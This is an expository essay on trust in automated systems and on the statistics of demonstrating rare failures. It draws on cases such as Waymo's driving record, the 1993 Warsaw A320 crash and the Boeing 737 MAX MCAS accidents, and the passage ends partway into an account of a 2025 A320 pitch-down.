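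Trust ratings didn't follow that division. Older adults gave transport 6.3, their highest rating, and health 3.8, their lowest. Students gave transport 5.0, about the same as consumer electronics (5.1), and health 4.0, about the same as banking (4.1). The cadets' ratings did not differ significantly between domains overall, but they rated health automation that decides or acts by itself at 2.7, compared with 6.2 for health automation that only provides information. That gap may reflect caution about high stakes, but the other groups didn't show it.

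Only the students' trust depended on whether the technology had worked. They rated their trust at 5.6 when it had and 3.5 when it hadn't. The older adults' ratings were 5.0 and 4.9, and the cadets' were 4.5 and 4.8.

These are opinions about stories, given by people who had nothing at stake. Each domain was also represented by only a few technologies, so the participants may have been reacting to automatic braking or insulin pumps in particular. The evidence of reliability in the stories can also be slight. In one, a pacemaker counts as reliable because its owner has had no trouble with it for six months, or about 4,400 hours. A pacemaker that failed on average once every 100,000 hours, or about 11 years, would still have about a 96% chance of getting through six months without failing.

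Stanton and Jensen (2021) tried to express the effect of the stakes as a formula in *Trust and Artificial Intelligence*, a draft paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which withdrew it in January 2023. They gauged whether a system's accuracy would seem good enough by dividing it by the task's risk, rated from 1 to 10. They imagined a doctor using an AI system for diagnosis in a critical care unit and a student using another to choose music, both 90 per cent accurate. The accuracy scores 0.09 for diagnosis, which has a risk of 10, and 0.45 for music, which has a risk of 2.

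The next step is to weight each score by how much accuracy matters to that user compared with eight other characteristics, such as safety and privacy. The doctor gives accuracy 9 of her 65 points, and the student gives it 9 of his 44. When the weights are multiplied by the scores, with an arithmetic error in the draft corrected, accuracy adds about 0.012 to the doctor's view of her system's technical trustworthiness and 0.092 to the student's view of his.

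Stanton and Jensen offered the formula only as an illustration. It reflects the fact that 90 per cent accuracy may be fine for songs and far too low for diagnoses, but it handles rare failures badly. Suppose engineers improved the diagnostic system until it was wrong once in a million cases instead of once in ten. Its accuracy score would rise only from 0.09 to just under 0.10, which is what a music system would get for being right one time in five. That improvement matters enormously when failures can kill, but it barely changes a score based on the percentage of correct answers.

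The formula also multiplies the user's view of the technology by a user experience score, so doubling that score doubles the user's trust. This may well describe how people behave, which was the draft's subject, and it fits the Playbook results. But it would be a dangerous rule for deciding how much a doctor should trust a diagnosis.

### What trust questionnaires measure

Much of this evidence comes from asking people how much they trust something, and researchers disagree about what the answers mean. The most widely used questionnaire, published by Jian, Bisantz and Drury in 2000, has 12 statements, some favourable to the system and some not. Researchers often reverse the scores for the unfavourable statements and average all 12 into a single trust score, which makes sense only if distrust is the opposite of trust.

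Trust and distrust are probably not opposite ends of a single scale. For *To trust or distrust AI* (2025), 1,485 people watched interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems and rated them on a questionnaire. Their answers fit two scales, one for trust and one for distrust, but did not fit a single scale. Someone can therefore score fairly high on both, like a manager who relies on a colleague but checks his figures.

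Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*, compared Jian's questionnaire with one that Chancey and colleagues adapted to fit Lee and See's division of trust into performance, process and purpose. They reanalysed four earlier experiments, in which 129 students used an imperfect warning system during simulated flying tasks. The two questionnaires were only weakly related, mainly because distrust on Jian's did not predict any of the three kinds of trust on Chancey's. Two researchers who gave the same operators different questionnaires could therefore reach different conclusions about the operators' trust.

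Reviewers for the HRI Scale Database also criticise how Jian and colleagues built their questionnaire. The researchers tested individual words, but the questionnaire consists of statements, and they did not report how they turned the words into statements.

All this affects how to read the Playbook study, which used Jian's questionnaire and reported an average trust score of 5.94 out of 7. Participants rated the favourable statements 5.40 on average and the unfavourable ones 1.27, which becomes 6.73 when reversed. They were therefore almost certain that Playbook wasn't deceptive or harmful, but they were less sure that it was dependable, and they differed more on that point. The single score combines the two opinions, so it isn't clear which of them correlated with finding the software attractive.

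Better questionnaires would still measure only attitudes. An operator who strongly agrees that a system is reliable would probably give the same answer whether it failed once in a million hours or once in 10 million, because her experience would be the same.

### Accidents caused by poor usability

Usability specialists might object that this draws too sharp a line between usability and safety, because equipment that is hard to use causes accidents. Suppose a nurse tries to enter a dose of 5.0 on a drug pump, but the decimal point key doesn't register and the small display makes the mistake easy to miss. The pump gives the patient ten times the intended dose, even though no part of it has failed. Specialists call this a use error. IEC 62366, the international standard for usability engineering in medical devices, requires manufacturers to look for use errors that could cause harm and to test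 their designs with users.

The software standard ISO/IEC 25010 also covers this problem, and its 2011 edition includes "user error protection" as part of usability. A similar case occurred on the railway at the Witham level crossing, where a punctuality setting also changed the warning time.

Good usability is necessary for safety, because a system that operators misread or set wrongly will hurt people however rarely its parts fail. But good usability is not evidence that failures are rare. Suppose 15 nurses each program a pump 20 times without a mistake. These 300 successes are a good sign that the controls are clear, but they are almost no evidence of whether the software has a fault that produces a wrong dose once in a million hours. They are limited evidence even about the nurses' own mistakes, because if nurses made one mistake in every 100 attempts, a test of this size would still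 show no mistakes about one time in 20.

Making a system more pleasant to use can make it less safe. An infusion pump that prompts the nurse to confirm any unusually large dose is slower and more irritating than one that doesn't. If the manufacturer removed that step, the pump would probably score better for efficiency and satisfaction, but more tenfold overdoses would reach patients. A hospital choosing a pump therefore needs to know how often nurses make dangerous mistakes with it, as well as whether they like it. It also needs separate evidence of how often the pump gives a wrong dose when the nurse has done everything right.

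## Believing that failures are rare enough

A nurse can reasonably believe that a drug pump gives a wrong dose less often than some rate, such as once in a million hours. She can't reasonably believe that it never will, because parts wear out, designers make mistakes, and a system with a perfect record may still contain a fault that nobody has triggered. Believing that a system works often enough therefore always involves a failure rate, even if the operator has never seen the figure.

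Software can have a failure rate even though it doesn't wear out. A program is either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification, as Butler and Finelli (1993) accept in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, but its inputs are unpredictable, and a faulty program fails on only some of them. It will fail every time those exact circumstances recur, as Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) explain in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*. Nobody knows in advance which circumstances will cause a failure or when they will arise, and the failure rate expresses that uncertainty. The rate therefore depends on where the program is used as well as on the program itself, and may change when the program moves to another hospital or city.

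### How rare is rare enough

The best-known target comes from civil aviation. American guidance requires that any failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely be so unlikely that none is expected in the life of all aircraft of that type. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, convert this into a failure rate. A modern type makes between 100 million and a billion flights, averaging about 90 minutes, so the rate has to be about one failure per billion hours or lower.

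Littlewood and Strigini (1993) write in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that, at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years has about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure. Since each aircraft has many critical systems, they don't find the target unreasonable. They also mention a processor for urban trains that must fail less than once in a trillion hours.

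Targets for self-driving cars are less settled. The United States has a little over ten fatal accidents per billion miles, so a car ten times safer would have about one. Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, thought a tenfold improvement "nowhere near good enough", because the German public would not accept even 320 deaths a year from driverless cars. Bloomfield and Rushby find it plausible that self-driving cars should be required to be 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers.

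Many industries use IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, which sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). Some systems, such as a reactor's emergency shutdown, act only when something else has gone wrong. Engineers call each such occasion a demand and rate these systems by the chance that they fail to respond to one. A SIL 1 system fails on between one in ten and one in 100 demands. Each higher level is ten times stricter, up to SIL 4, which allows at most one failure in 10,000 demands.

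### What a clean record supports

The formula for the chance of a failure-free career also works in reverse, from a clean record to a limit on the failure rate. With an hourly rate of λ, the chance of *n* hours without a failure is *e*^(−λ*n*). A statistician can ask how high λ could be before a run this clean had less than a 5 per cent chance of happening:

*e*^(−λ*n*) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

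If a system has run for *n* hours without a failure, we can be 95 per cent confident that it fails no more than three times per *n* hours. The same rule applies to *n* demands without a failure. A 45,000-hour career without a failure therefore supports only the claim that the system fails no more than once in 15,000 hours.

The 95 per cent describes how reliably the method produces a bound above the true failure rate. To say that the rate itself has a 95 per cent chance of being below the bound, an assessor would also need to have judged, before the test, how likely different failure rates were, as Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) explain in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*.

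Dividing three by the target failure rate gives the hours of failure-free operation needed to demonstrate that rate with about 95% confidence. A target of one failure per billion hours requires 3 billion hours, which a fleet flying 3 million hours a year would take 1,000 years to accumulate. The targets for the safety integrity levels require much less operating time.

| Level | Highest chance of failure per demand | Clean demands needed for 95% confidence |
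|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | about 30 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | about 300 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |

Even these numbers are hard to justify. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the test cases must be a random sample of what the system will encounter in use, and that each result must be judged correctly. The calculation also assumes that test results are statistically independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, examine how an assessor can allow for doubt about this assumption. A single failure during testing raises the bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*.

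Utah is running a small version of this exercise. In October 2026 it began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, choosing from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. Becker's Hospital Review reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026) that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

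If the physicians find no errors in the first 100 cases, the 95 per cent upper bound on the error rate is 3 per cent. After 500 cases without an error, it is 0.6 per cent, or about one patient in 170. That may well be good enough for an AI system that prescribes acne creams, because most mistakes would do little lasting harm. It would be far too weak for one that starts patients on blood thinners. A system that made a dangerous choice for one patient in 1,000 would still have about a 61 per cent chance of treating 500 patients without making one.

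### Why testing can't reach one in a billion

In 1993, researchers argued in two papers that testing could never establish the reliability that aviation demands of software. In one of them, Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a target of a one in a billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this target runs for an average of 10 billion hours between failures. Testing one copy until it failed would take about 1.14 million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years. Fault-tolerant systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

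Repairing each fault as it appears and projecting the improvement forwards can still require impractically long testing. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli reanalysed, a program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after the first repair and on fewer than 0.1 per cent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target. Finding the last one would take about 340,000 years, because the faults that remain are those that rarely cause failures. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error about once in 5,000 years of running.

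Another hope was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the majority decide, but programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases. If each version failed once in a million runs, independently of the others, two would fail together about three times in a trillion runs. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict.

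Testing can't justify the assumption of independence either. Suppose that each version fails once in 100,000 hours and that two fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably reveal no joint failures. Engineers who concluded that the versions were independent would overstate the system's reliability by a factor of more than 300.

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for software that rarely receives input. Flight-control software handles ten or more inputs a second, but a program that received one a day and could process it in a tenth of a second could be tested on enough cases in about 16 months. This helps explain why testing can show that software meets the low-demand targets of IEC 61508. Even so, *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4 while recognising that such tests can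 hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

Littlewood and Strigini ask a question that may be closer to an operator's own: after *t* hours without a failure, what is the chance of another *s* hours without one? They begin with an observer who considers every failure rate equally plausible, which is close to complete ignorance. After the clean run, the observer gives each rate a weight proportional to *e*^(−λ*t*), the chance that a system with that rate would have survived so far. Averaging the chance of surviving a further *s* hours, *e*^(−λ*s*), over those weights gives a simple answer:

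chance of surviving another *s* hours = *t*/(*t* + *s*)

When *s* equals *t*, the probability is one half. A system that has run perfectly for 1,000 hours therefore has a 50 per cent chance of running perfectly for another 1,000, and a 10 per cent chance of doing so for another 9,000.

Real engineers know something about a system before they test it, so Littlewood and Strigini also work backwards. They suppose that a system has passed a 1,000-hour test and ask what an observer must have believed beforehand to give it a 50 per cent chance of lasting another million hours. In one of their examples, the observer must already have given it a 46 per cent chance of lasting that long. Nearly all the observer's confidence therefore existed before the test and had to come from something other than testing.

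### How doubt swamps a small number

Confidence of that kind usually comes from expert judgement, which can be wrong. A finished safety argument should therefore state both how safe the system is and how confident anyone can be in that assessment (Bloomfield and Rushby, *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, 2024).

Suppose an expert is 99 per cent confident that a shutdown system fails on no more than one demand in 10,000. The other 1 per cent covers everything that might be wrong with her reasoning, such as unrepresentative tests or a misread specification. In *Confidence*, Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007) calculate how bad this could be. Call her doubt *x* and the failure probability she claims *y*. In the worst case, the system fails with probability *y* if she is right and on every demand if she is wrong. The chance that it fails on the next demand is then:

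(1 − *x*)*y* + *x* = *x* + *y* − *xy*

With *x* at 0.01 and *y* at 0.0001, this comes to about 0.0101, which is roughly 100 times the figure she claimed. Almost all of the total comes from the doubt. If the engineers improved the system until she could claim one failure in a million with the same confidence, the result would still be about 0.01.

A plant that needed a failure probability of one in 1,000 could use an expert's claim of one in 10,000 only if she were at least 99.91 per cent confident in it. For a requirement of one in 100,000, she would need to be more than 99.999 per cent confident. Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that real experts would ever claim such confidence, or that anyone would believe them if they did.

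An unfamiliar input or an error in the specification may well make a system fail completely, so it is less absurd than it may seem to assume that the system fails every time if the expert is mistaken. If she could show that her estimate was wrong by a factor of 100 at most, the chance of failure would be about 0.0002, only twice her claim. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that an assessor could use a limit like this but think it harder to defend than the assumption of certain failure.

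Milder assumptions can also raise the figure. Bloomfield and colleagues asked 12 experts from several European countries to assess a nuclear safety function. Three doubted the system and gave it very high failure rates. The other nine were about 90 per cent confident that it was SIL 2 or better, but their answers implied an average failure probability of 0.01, which is the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2. A small chance that the system is much worse than expected raises the average far more than a similar chance that it is much better lowers it.

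### What earlier knowledge adds

Operators and regulators usually know something about a system before it starts work. They may know that its design is simple, that independent engineers have checked it, or that its makers have built similar systems. Bayesian statistics combines such knowledge with test results, but normally requires an expert to assign a probability to every possible failure rate, which few people can do honestly.

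Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a partial statement of an expert's prior beliefs. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an expert who will say only that she is 80 per cent confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. Many different sets of beliefs would fit that statement. The method finds the one that leads to the worst conclusion after the tests, and reports that conclusion.

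Bishop and colleagues consider an expert who is 99 per cent confident that a system fails on no more than one demand in 2,000 (0.0005), and another who shares that confidence and is also 90 per cent confident that the system has no faults. The table gives the worst-case chance of failure on the next demand.

| Clean demands so far | 99% confident of at most 0.0005 | Also 90% confident of no faults |
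|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0105 | 0.0100 |
| 1 | 0.0030 | 0.0026 |
| 50 | 0.00057 | 0.00012 |
| 1,000 | 0.00050 | 0.00003 |

Before any tests, the expert's 1 per cent of doubt still outweighs her claim. But a system that fails every time can't pass even one test, so the first few successes rule out the worst possibilities. After 50 successes, the estimated probability of failure is almost as low as she claimed. Without any earlier knowledge, 50 successes would support a bound no lower than 6 per cent.

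The figure in the middle column never falls below 0.0005, however many tests the system passes, because the expert did not say how likely lower rates were. It can fall below 0.0005 if the expert also has some confidence that the system is free of faults. Bishop and colleagues think an expert could reasonably believe this of a very simple system whose correctness engineers have checked mathematically. They find it harder to see how anyone could justify believing that a complex system has faults but almost never fails.

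All of this depends on whether the expert's 99 per cent is justified, and a good track record is weaker support than it seems. If all *n* systems produced by a company's methods have succeeded, and the assessor began with no opinion, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next one succeeds at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten successes out of ten give about 92 per cent. Reaching 99 per cent would take 98 successes out of 98, and the makers would have to know that each system was as reliable as intended.

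In the early 1990s, the builders of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England at first had to show that its emergency shutdown software would fail on no more than one demand in 10,000. Bishop and colleagues report that the industry's experts could not agree that the evidence supported that figure with enough confidence. A review of the whole plant found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system could also shut the reactor down. The regulators accepted the less strict requirement, and extensive tests after licensing supported it. About 4,600 demands without a failure are enough to support a figure of one in 1,000 with 99 per cent confidence.

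Airliners can't rely on such a simple solution, because their software often has to work continuously. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that makers can still justify flying them by examining the design thoroughly and then extending the claim of reliability in stages, which engineers call bootstrapping. If engineers are 95 per cent confident that a system contains no faults, and it runs for *n* hours without failing, they can expect another 10*n* hours without a failure. At first, only a few aircraft are in service, so 10,000 hours of testing might cover the 100,000 hours of the first year. If that year passes without a failure, it supports a larger fleet in the second year, and so on.

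The tests contribute less to this argument than they appear to. If the engineers' 5 per cent of doubt takes the worst possible form, testing reduces the chance of a failure in the next 10*n* hours only from 5 per cent to about 4 per cent, so most of the confidence comes from examining the design. A 4 per cent chance of a catastrophe would be hard to accept in an airliner, so its makers need to be much more than 95 per cent confident before it carries passengers.

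### Waymo's record

Self-driving taxis have now driven far enough to test some of these ideas. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock, of the American research organisation RAND, calculated how far such cars would have to drive to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. The United States had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing three by that rate gives 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would take about 12 and a half years to cover that distance.

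Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, Fortune reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). It has presumably passed 275 million since. Driving that distance without a death would show only that its cars were no worse than the average driver. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and showing that the cars were ten times safer than the average driver would take 2.75 billion miles without a death.

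Waymo bases its own case mainly on injuries, which are far more common than deaths, so a difference can be detected much sooner. Over those 270 million miles, the company found that its cars were in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. A difference that large is unlikely to be luck. For example, if human drivers would have had 1,000 injury crashes over the same distance, Waymo's cars would have had 180, and chance would rarely move that number outside a range of about 155 to 205.

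This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on the roads where the cars have driven. It depends on Waymo having chosen a fair comparison, since human drivers also use roads and drive in weather that its cars may avoid. It is weaker evidence about deaths, because fatal crashes may have different causes from those that cause injuries.

### What an average rate hides

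On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said no collisions or injuries resulted. It paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, but its cars continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

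None of these incidents affected the injury statistics, because nobody was hurt. Even if people had been hurt, the average might barely have changed. Suppose one mile in every 1,000 passes through a closure like this, and the cars have ten times as many injury crashes there as human drivers do. If they had 82 per cent fewer everywhere else, they would still have about 81 per cent fewer overall. That might satisfy a passenger choosing how to cross the city, but a worker repairing the road faces the higher rate every day.

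The company can reasonably reply that human drivers also crash into roadworks, and that keeping its cars off the road would leave more journeys to human drivers, who crash more often. That argument supports letting the cars drive where their record is good, but it only weakly supports letting them drive through freeway closures, because a record from city streets is little evidence of how they will behave there. California made roughly this distinction in its decision.

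An average can also mix failures with very different consequences. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) imagine a monitor that can overrule a car's driving software. In their invented log of 50,000 decisions, its only mistakes are two unnecessary interventions and two failures to intervene when it should have. If the log recorded only "four failures", nobody could tell whether the monitor had missed two dangerous manoeuvres or four. They show that assessors using such coarse records can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they try to be cautious.

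### Whether new software resets the record

By the end of November 2026 Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, according to Carscoops's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). When a fix arrives, it will raise the question of how well the 270 million miles represent the updated software, because Waymo has changed its software many times over that distance and no single version has driven all of it.

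On the strictest view, every change resets *n* to zero. Littlewood and Strigini come close to this view for safety-critical software, because a repair can introduce a new fault and there is no limit to how much harm that fault could do. They think the only way to become highly confident in a repair is to run the software for a long time without seeing a failure caused by the repair. A fleet that drove 5 million miles a week would need more than a year to cover 275 million miles, and on the strictest view its operator could not change the software during that time.

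That rule would make it very costly to correct known dangers. Bloomfield and Rushby report a statistical model by Bishop in which, under plausible assumptions, finding and repairing faults makes a fleet considerably safer in the long run, even if some repairs are imperfect and the fleet keeps operating in the meantime. Aviation regulators generally require airlines to correct known faults while most aircraft continue to fly, although they grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019.

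In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference to carry some of an old system's record over to a replacement that its makers believe is better. How much carries over depends on how confident the assessor is that the new system is no worse. An engineer who has changed one line and can trace everything it affects may have good grounds for that confidence, but one who has retrained the whole driving system on new data will usually have to rely much more on fresh tests.

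Bloomfield and Rushby report that Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in the safety of self-driving cars, similarly rejects bootstrapping when it rests only on tests and accumulating miles, but accepts it when the makers had good grounds for confidence beforehand. He also objects that the first people to use a system bear more risk than later users. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this unequal risk ethical as long as it is tolerable at every stage. This is easier to accept for passengers, who can decline the ride, than for road workers and police officers, who meet the cars without having chosen to.

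## Believing that the system will do nothing unexpected

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed in the rain at Warsaw with a strong tailwind. Airliners slow down partly by raising spoilers, panels on the wings that destroy lift, and partly by reversing the engines' thrust. Either could cause a crash in the air, so the A320's computers blocked both until sensors showed that the aircraft was on the ground. The reversers needed weight on both main landing gear legs, and the spoilers needed either that or wheels that were turning fast. But the aircraft came down on its right wheels, which slid on the water instead of spinning up, and the left wheels did not touch for about nine seconds. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway into an embankment, and two people died.

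Polish investigators mainly blamed the crew's decisions in the shifting wind, but they also cited the design of the braking logic. The sensors, computers and brakes had all met their specifications. A pilot who knew that each of them failed less than once in a billion hours would have had no warning of what happened at Warsaw. Pilots also need to believe that working equipment won't do anything harmful and unexpected.

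### Five sources of surprise

Bloomfield and Rushby use the term "system failure" for a failure in which components that are all working correctly interact in a way nobody anticipated. Their examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the loss of Air France flight 447. Such interactions are one of at least five sources of unexpected behaviour, and identifying each source requires asking a different question.

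| Source | Question that identifies it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A broken part | Would a new copy of the part have behaved differently? | A worn valve in a drug pump sticks open |
| A wrong specification | Did one component do what its specification required, when the specification itself was wrong? | The A320's rule for recognising the ground |
| An unnoticed mode | Would the operator have predicted the behaviour if she had known which mode was active? | An autopilot holds a rate of descent when the pilot thinks it is holding an angle |
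| Use outside the operating domain | Would the system have behaved well in the conditions its designers planned for? | Automatic Route Setting when trains run out of order |
| Interaction between sound components | Is each component's behaviour sensible on its own, and harmful only in combination? | The two delays at the Witham level crossing |

Replacing equipment fixes a problem only if the equipment is broken. If a new unit does the same thing in the same circumstances, the cause is the design or how people are using it.

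Accidents often have more than one of these causes. The Warsaw accident resulted mainly from a wrong specification, but the tailwind probably also exceeded the A320's landing limit, which would have put the aircraft outside its operating domain. Attacks such as hacking and jamming can also make equipment behave unexpectedly, but they need separate defences.

### Automation surprise and mode confusion

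"Automation Surprises," a 1997 review by Sarter, Woods and Billings, describes how pilots and other operators lose track of what their equipment is doing. An automation surprise occurs when the automation does something its operator didn't expect, or doesn't do something she did. Pilots in these situations ask what the system is doing, why, and what it will do next.

Many of these surprises involve modes. A mode is a setting that determines which rules the equipment follows, so the same autopilot may level off at 3,000 feet in one mode and climb through it in another. Mode confusion occurs when the operator believes one mode is active but the equipment is in another. Operators can avoid it fairly easily when modes change only at their command. On modern flight decks, however, modes can also change when the aircraft reaches a certain altitude, or as a side effect of a command the pilot gave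 for another reason.

A recent example comes from the Boeing 737 MAX. Its flight management computer stores the planned route, including limits on altitude and speed along the way. In vertical navigation mode (VNAV), the aircraft follows those limits automatically. AirNav Radar's *FAA Reviews Software Issue on Boeing 737 MAX* describes how two recent versions of the software can drop out of VNAV:

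1. During a precision approach, the crew decides not to land and starts a go-around, which means climbing away to try again.
2. The crew then changes the stored flight plan, perhaps because a controller has given them a different route.
3. The flight guidance may switch from VNAV to another mode, such as "level change" or "vertical speed".
4. The aircraft no longer follows the altitude and speed limits in the stored route, so the crew has to observe them.

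Suppose the route requires the aircraft to stay at 3,000 feet until it has passed beneath other traffic, and then climb to 5,000. The pilot has selected 5,000 feet as her final altitude. In VNAV, the aircraft would level off at 3,000. In level change, it would climb straight to 5,000, as that mode is designed to do.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reviewed the problem and decided in October 2026 that it was not a safety risk. Ostrower (2026), in *Why U.S. airlines balked at adopting Boeing's latest 737 Max software versions*, reports the FAA's reasoning that pilots keep full control of the aircraft and that the indications to them are "clear and unambiguous". This argument is reasonable if the pilots look at the indications, but a go-around is one of the busiest moments of a flight. Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens tracked the eyes of 20 airline pilots in a simulator in 2007 and found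 that the pilots often failed to notice automatic mode changes on the display.

Pilots are also much less likely to be surprised by a quirk they have heard about. The Canadian airline WestJet told Boeing about this one in November 2024, but Boeing did not tell its other customers for nearly two years, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Airlines may refuse delivery as FAA to certify Boeing jet*. Boeing concluded in February 2025 that the quirk wasn't a safety issue, and began a formal review only after operators sent more information.

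Ostrower reports that US airlines had avoided the newer software for years because of other glitches, and preferred a version almost a decade old. Southwest and United told Boeing that they would not accept new aircraft with the affected software. An old version may well have as many faults as a new one, but pilots and airlines have had years to find them.

### The Boeing 737 MAX crashes

The best-known case of unexpected behaviour in recent aviation had already involved the 737 MAX. A Lion Air flight crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157. In both crashes, software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down because one sensor was giving a false reading.

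Boeing added MCAS to keep the MAX's handling consistent with earlier 737s, according to the FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020). This purpose was narrower than stall protection, which is how people often describe MCAS. The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, in a different position on the wing. At a high angle of attack, when the wing meets the air at a steep angle, the new engine housings produce extra lift and the nose rises too easily. MCAS compensated by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It operated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up.

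MCAS originally acted only at high speed and moved the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. It also required two signals, a high angle of attack and a high force on the aircraft from turning or pulling up. In 2016, after flight tests, Boeing extended it to lower speeds, where the stabiliser has to move further to have the same effect. Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and made a high angle of attack enough to trigger the system. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight. A pilot could interrupt MCAS with the trim switches on her control column, but if the sensor still showed a high angle five seconds after she released them, MCAS started again.

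Boeing's engineers assumed that if MCAS moved the stabiliser wrongly, a pilot would recognise the problem and begin to correct it within about four seconds. They therefore classed the malfunction as "major" in normal flight. Under the certification rules, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, but a malfunction with major effects may occur up to about once in 100,000 hours, so relying on one sensor was acceptable.

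MCAS moved the stabiliser at about 0.27 degrees per second, so it would move it about 1.1 degrees in four seconds and the full 2.5 degrees within ten. In 2020, a US House committee reported that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had judged the result catastrophic.

Boeing did not describe MCAS in the pilots' manual. It wanted airlines to be able to move pilots from older 737s to the MAX without simulator training, which would have taken time and money. In a 2021 agreement with the US Justice Department, the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA staff who decided what training pilots needed. A jury acquitted one of them of fraud the following year. The MAX was also supposed to show an alert when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but on most of the fleet the alert didn't work, because the software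 linked it to an optional display that many airlines had not bought. Boeing discovered the fault in 2017 and planned to fix it in 2020.

The day before the Lion Air crash, mechanics fitted the aircraft with a second-hand sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. The crew who flew it that night struggled with the same nose-down movements until they cut the power to the stabiliser's motor and continued to Jakarta. They did not fully record what had happened. The next morning, the captain countered MCAS more than 20 times before handing control to his first officer, who countered it less strongly.

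Indonesia's accident investigators listed nine contributing factors, including the false assumptions about pilots' reactions, the reliance on one sensor, the missing guidance on MCAS, the alert that didn't work and the badly calibrated replacement sensor. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that when Boeing tested pilots' reactions to a false MCAS activation, it simulated only the movement of the stabiliser. A false sensor reading also makes the control column shake to warn of a stall and brings up airspeed and altitude warnings, so the real crews had to pick out one problem from several.

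After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the FAA reminded pilots how to cut the power to the stabiliser. The FAA also estimated that without a design change, the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, or roughly one every three years. It allowed the MAX to keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The Ethiopian crew cut the power, but the aircraft was by then flying too fast for them to turn the stabiliser back by hand. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Ethiopian investigators attributed the crash to MCAS in their final report. American and French investigators agreed that MCAS played a central part, but objected that the report did not adequately cover the crew's handling of the aircraft, including its speed.

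A 737 MAX pilot in October 2018 would have been wrong to believe that the aircraft would do nothing harmful besides its job, that it would show when a sensor failed, or that she could take over in time. She had no way to discover any of this, because the manual left it out. Boeing had the test pilot's reaction time and knew about the missing alert. The FAA could have learned more if Boeing had been open about the change in 2016, or if the agency had delegated less of the review to Boeing's employees. The pilot would also have been wrong to believe that the makers were competent and candid, and her other beliefs depended on that one.

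The redesigned MCAS compares both sensors and acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high. The FAA and other regulators concluded that MAX pilots needed special training, including time in a full flight simulator. The FAA (2026) certified a smaller version of the aircraft, the MAX 7, in August 2026 and stated that it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments, human factors and crew alerts.

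### The Airbus A320 pitch-down of October 2025

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose suddenly dropped. The autopilot stayed on and corrected the movement after four or five seconds, when the aircraft had lost about 100 feet. NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that reproduces the American investigators' records, lists 22 minor injuries among the 124 people on board. The crew diverted to Tampa.

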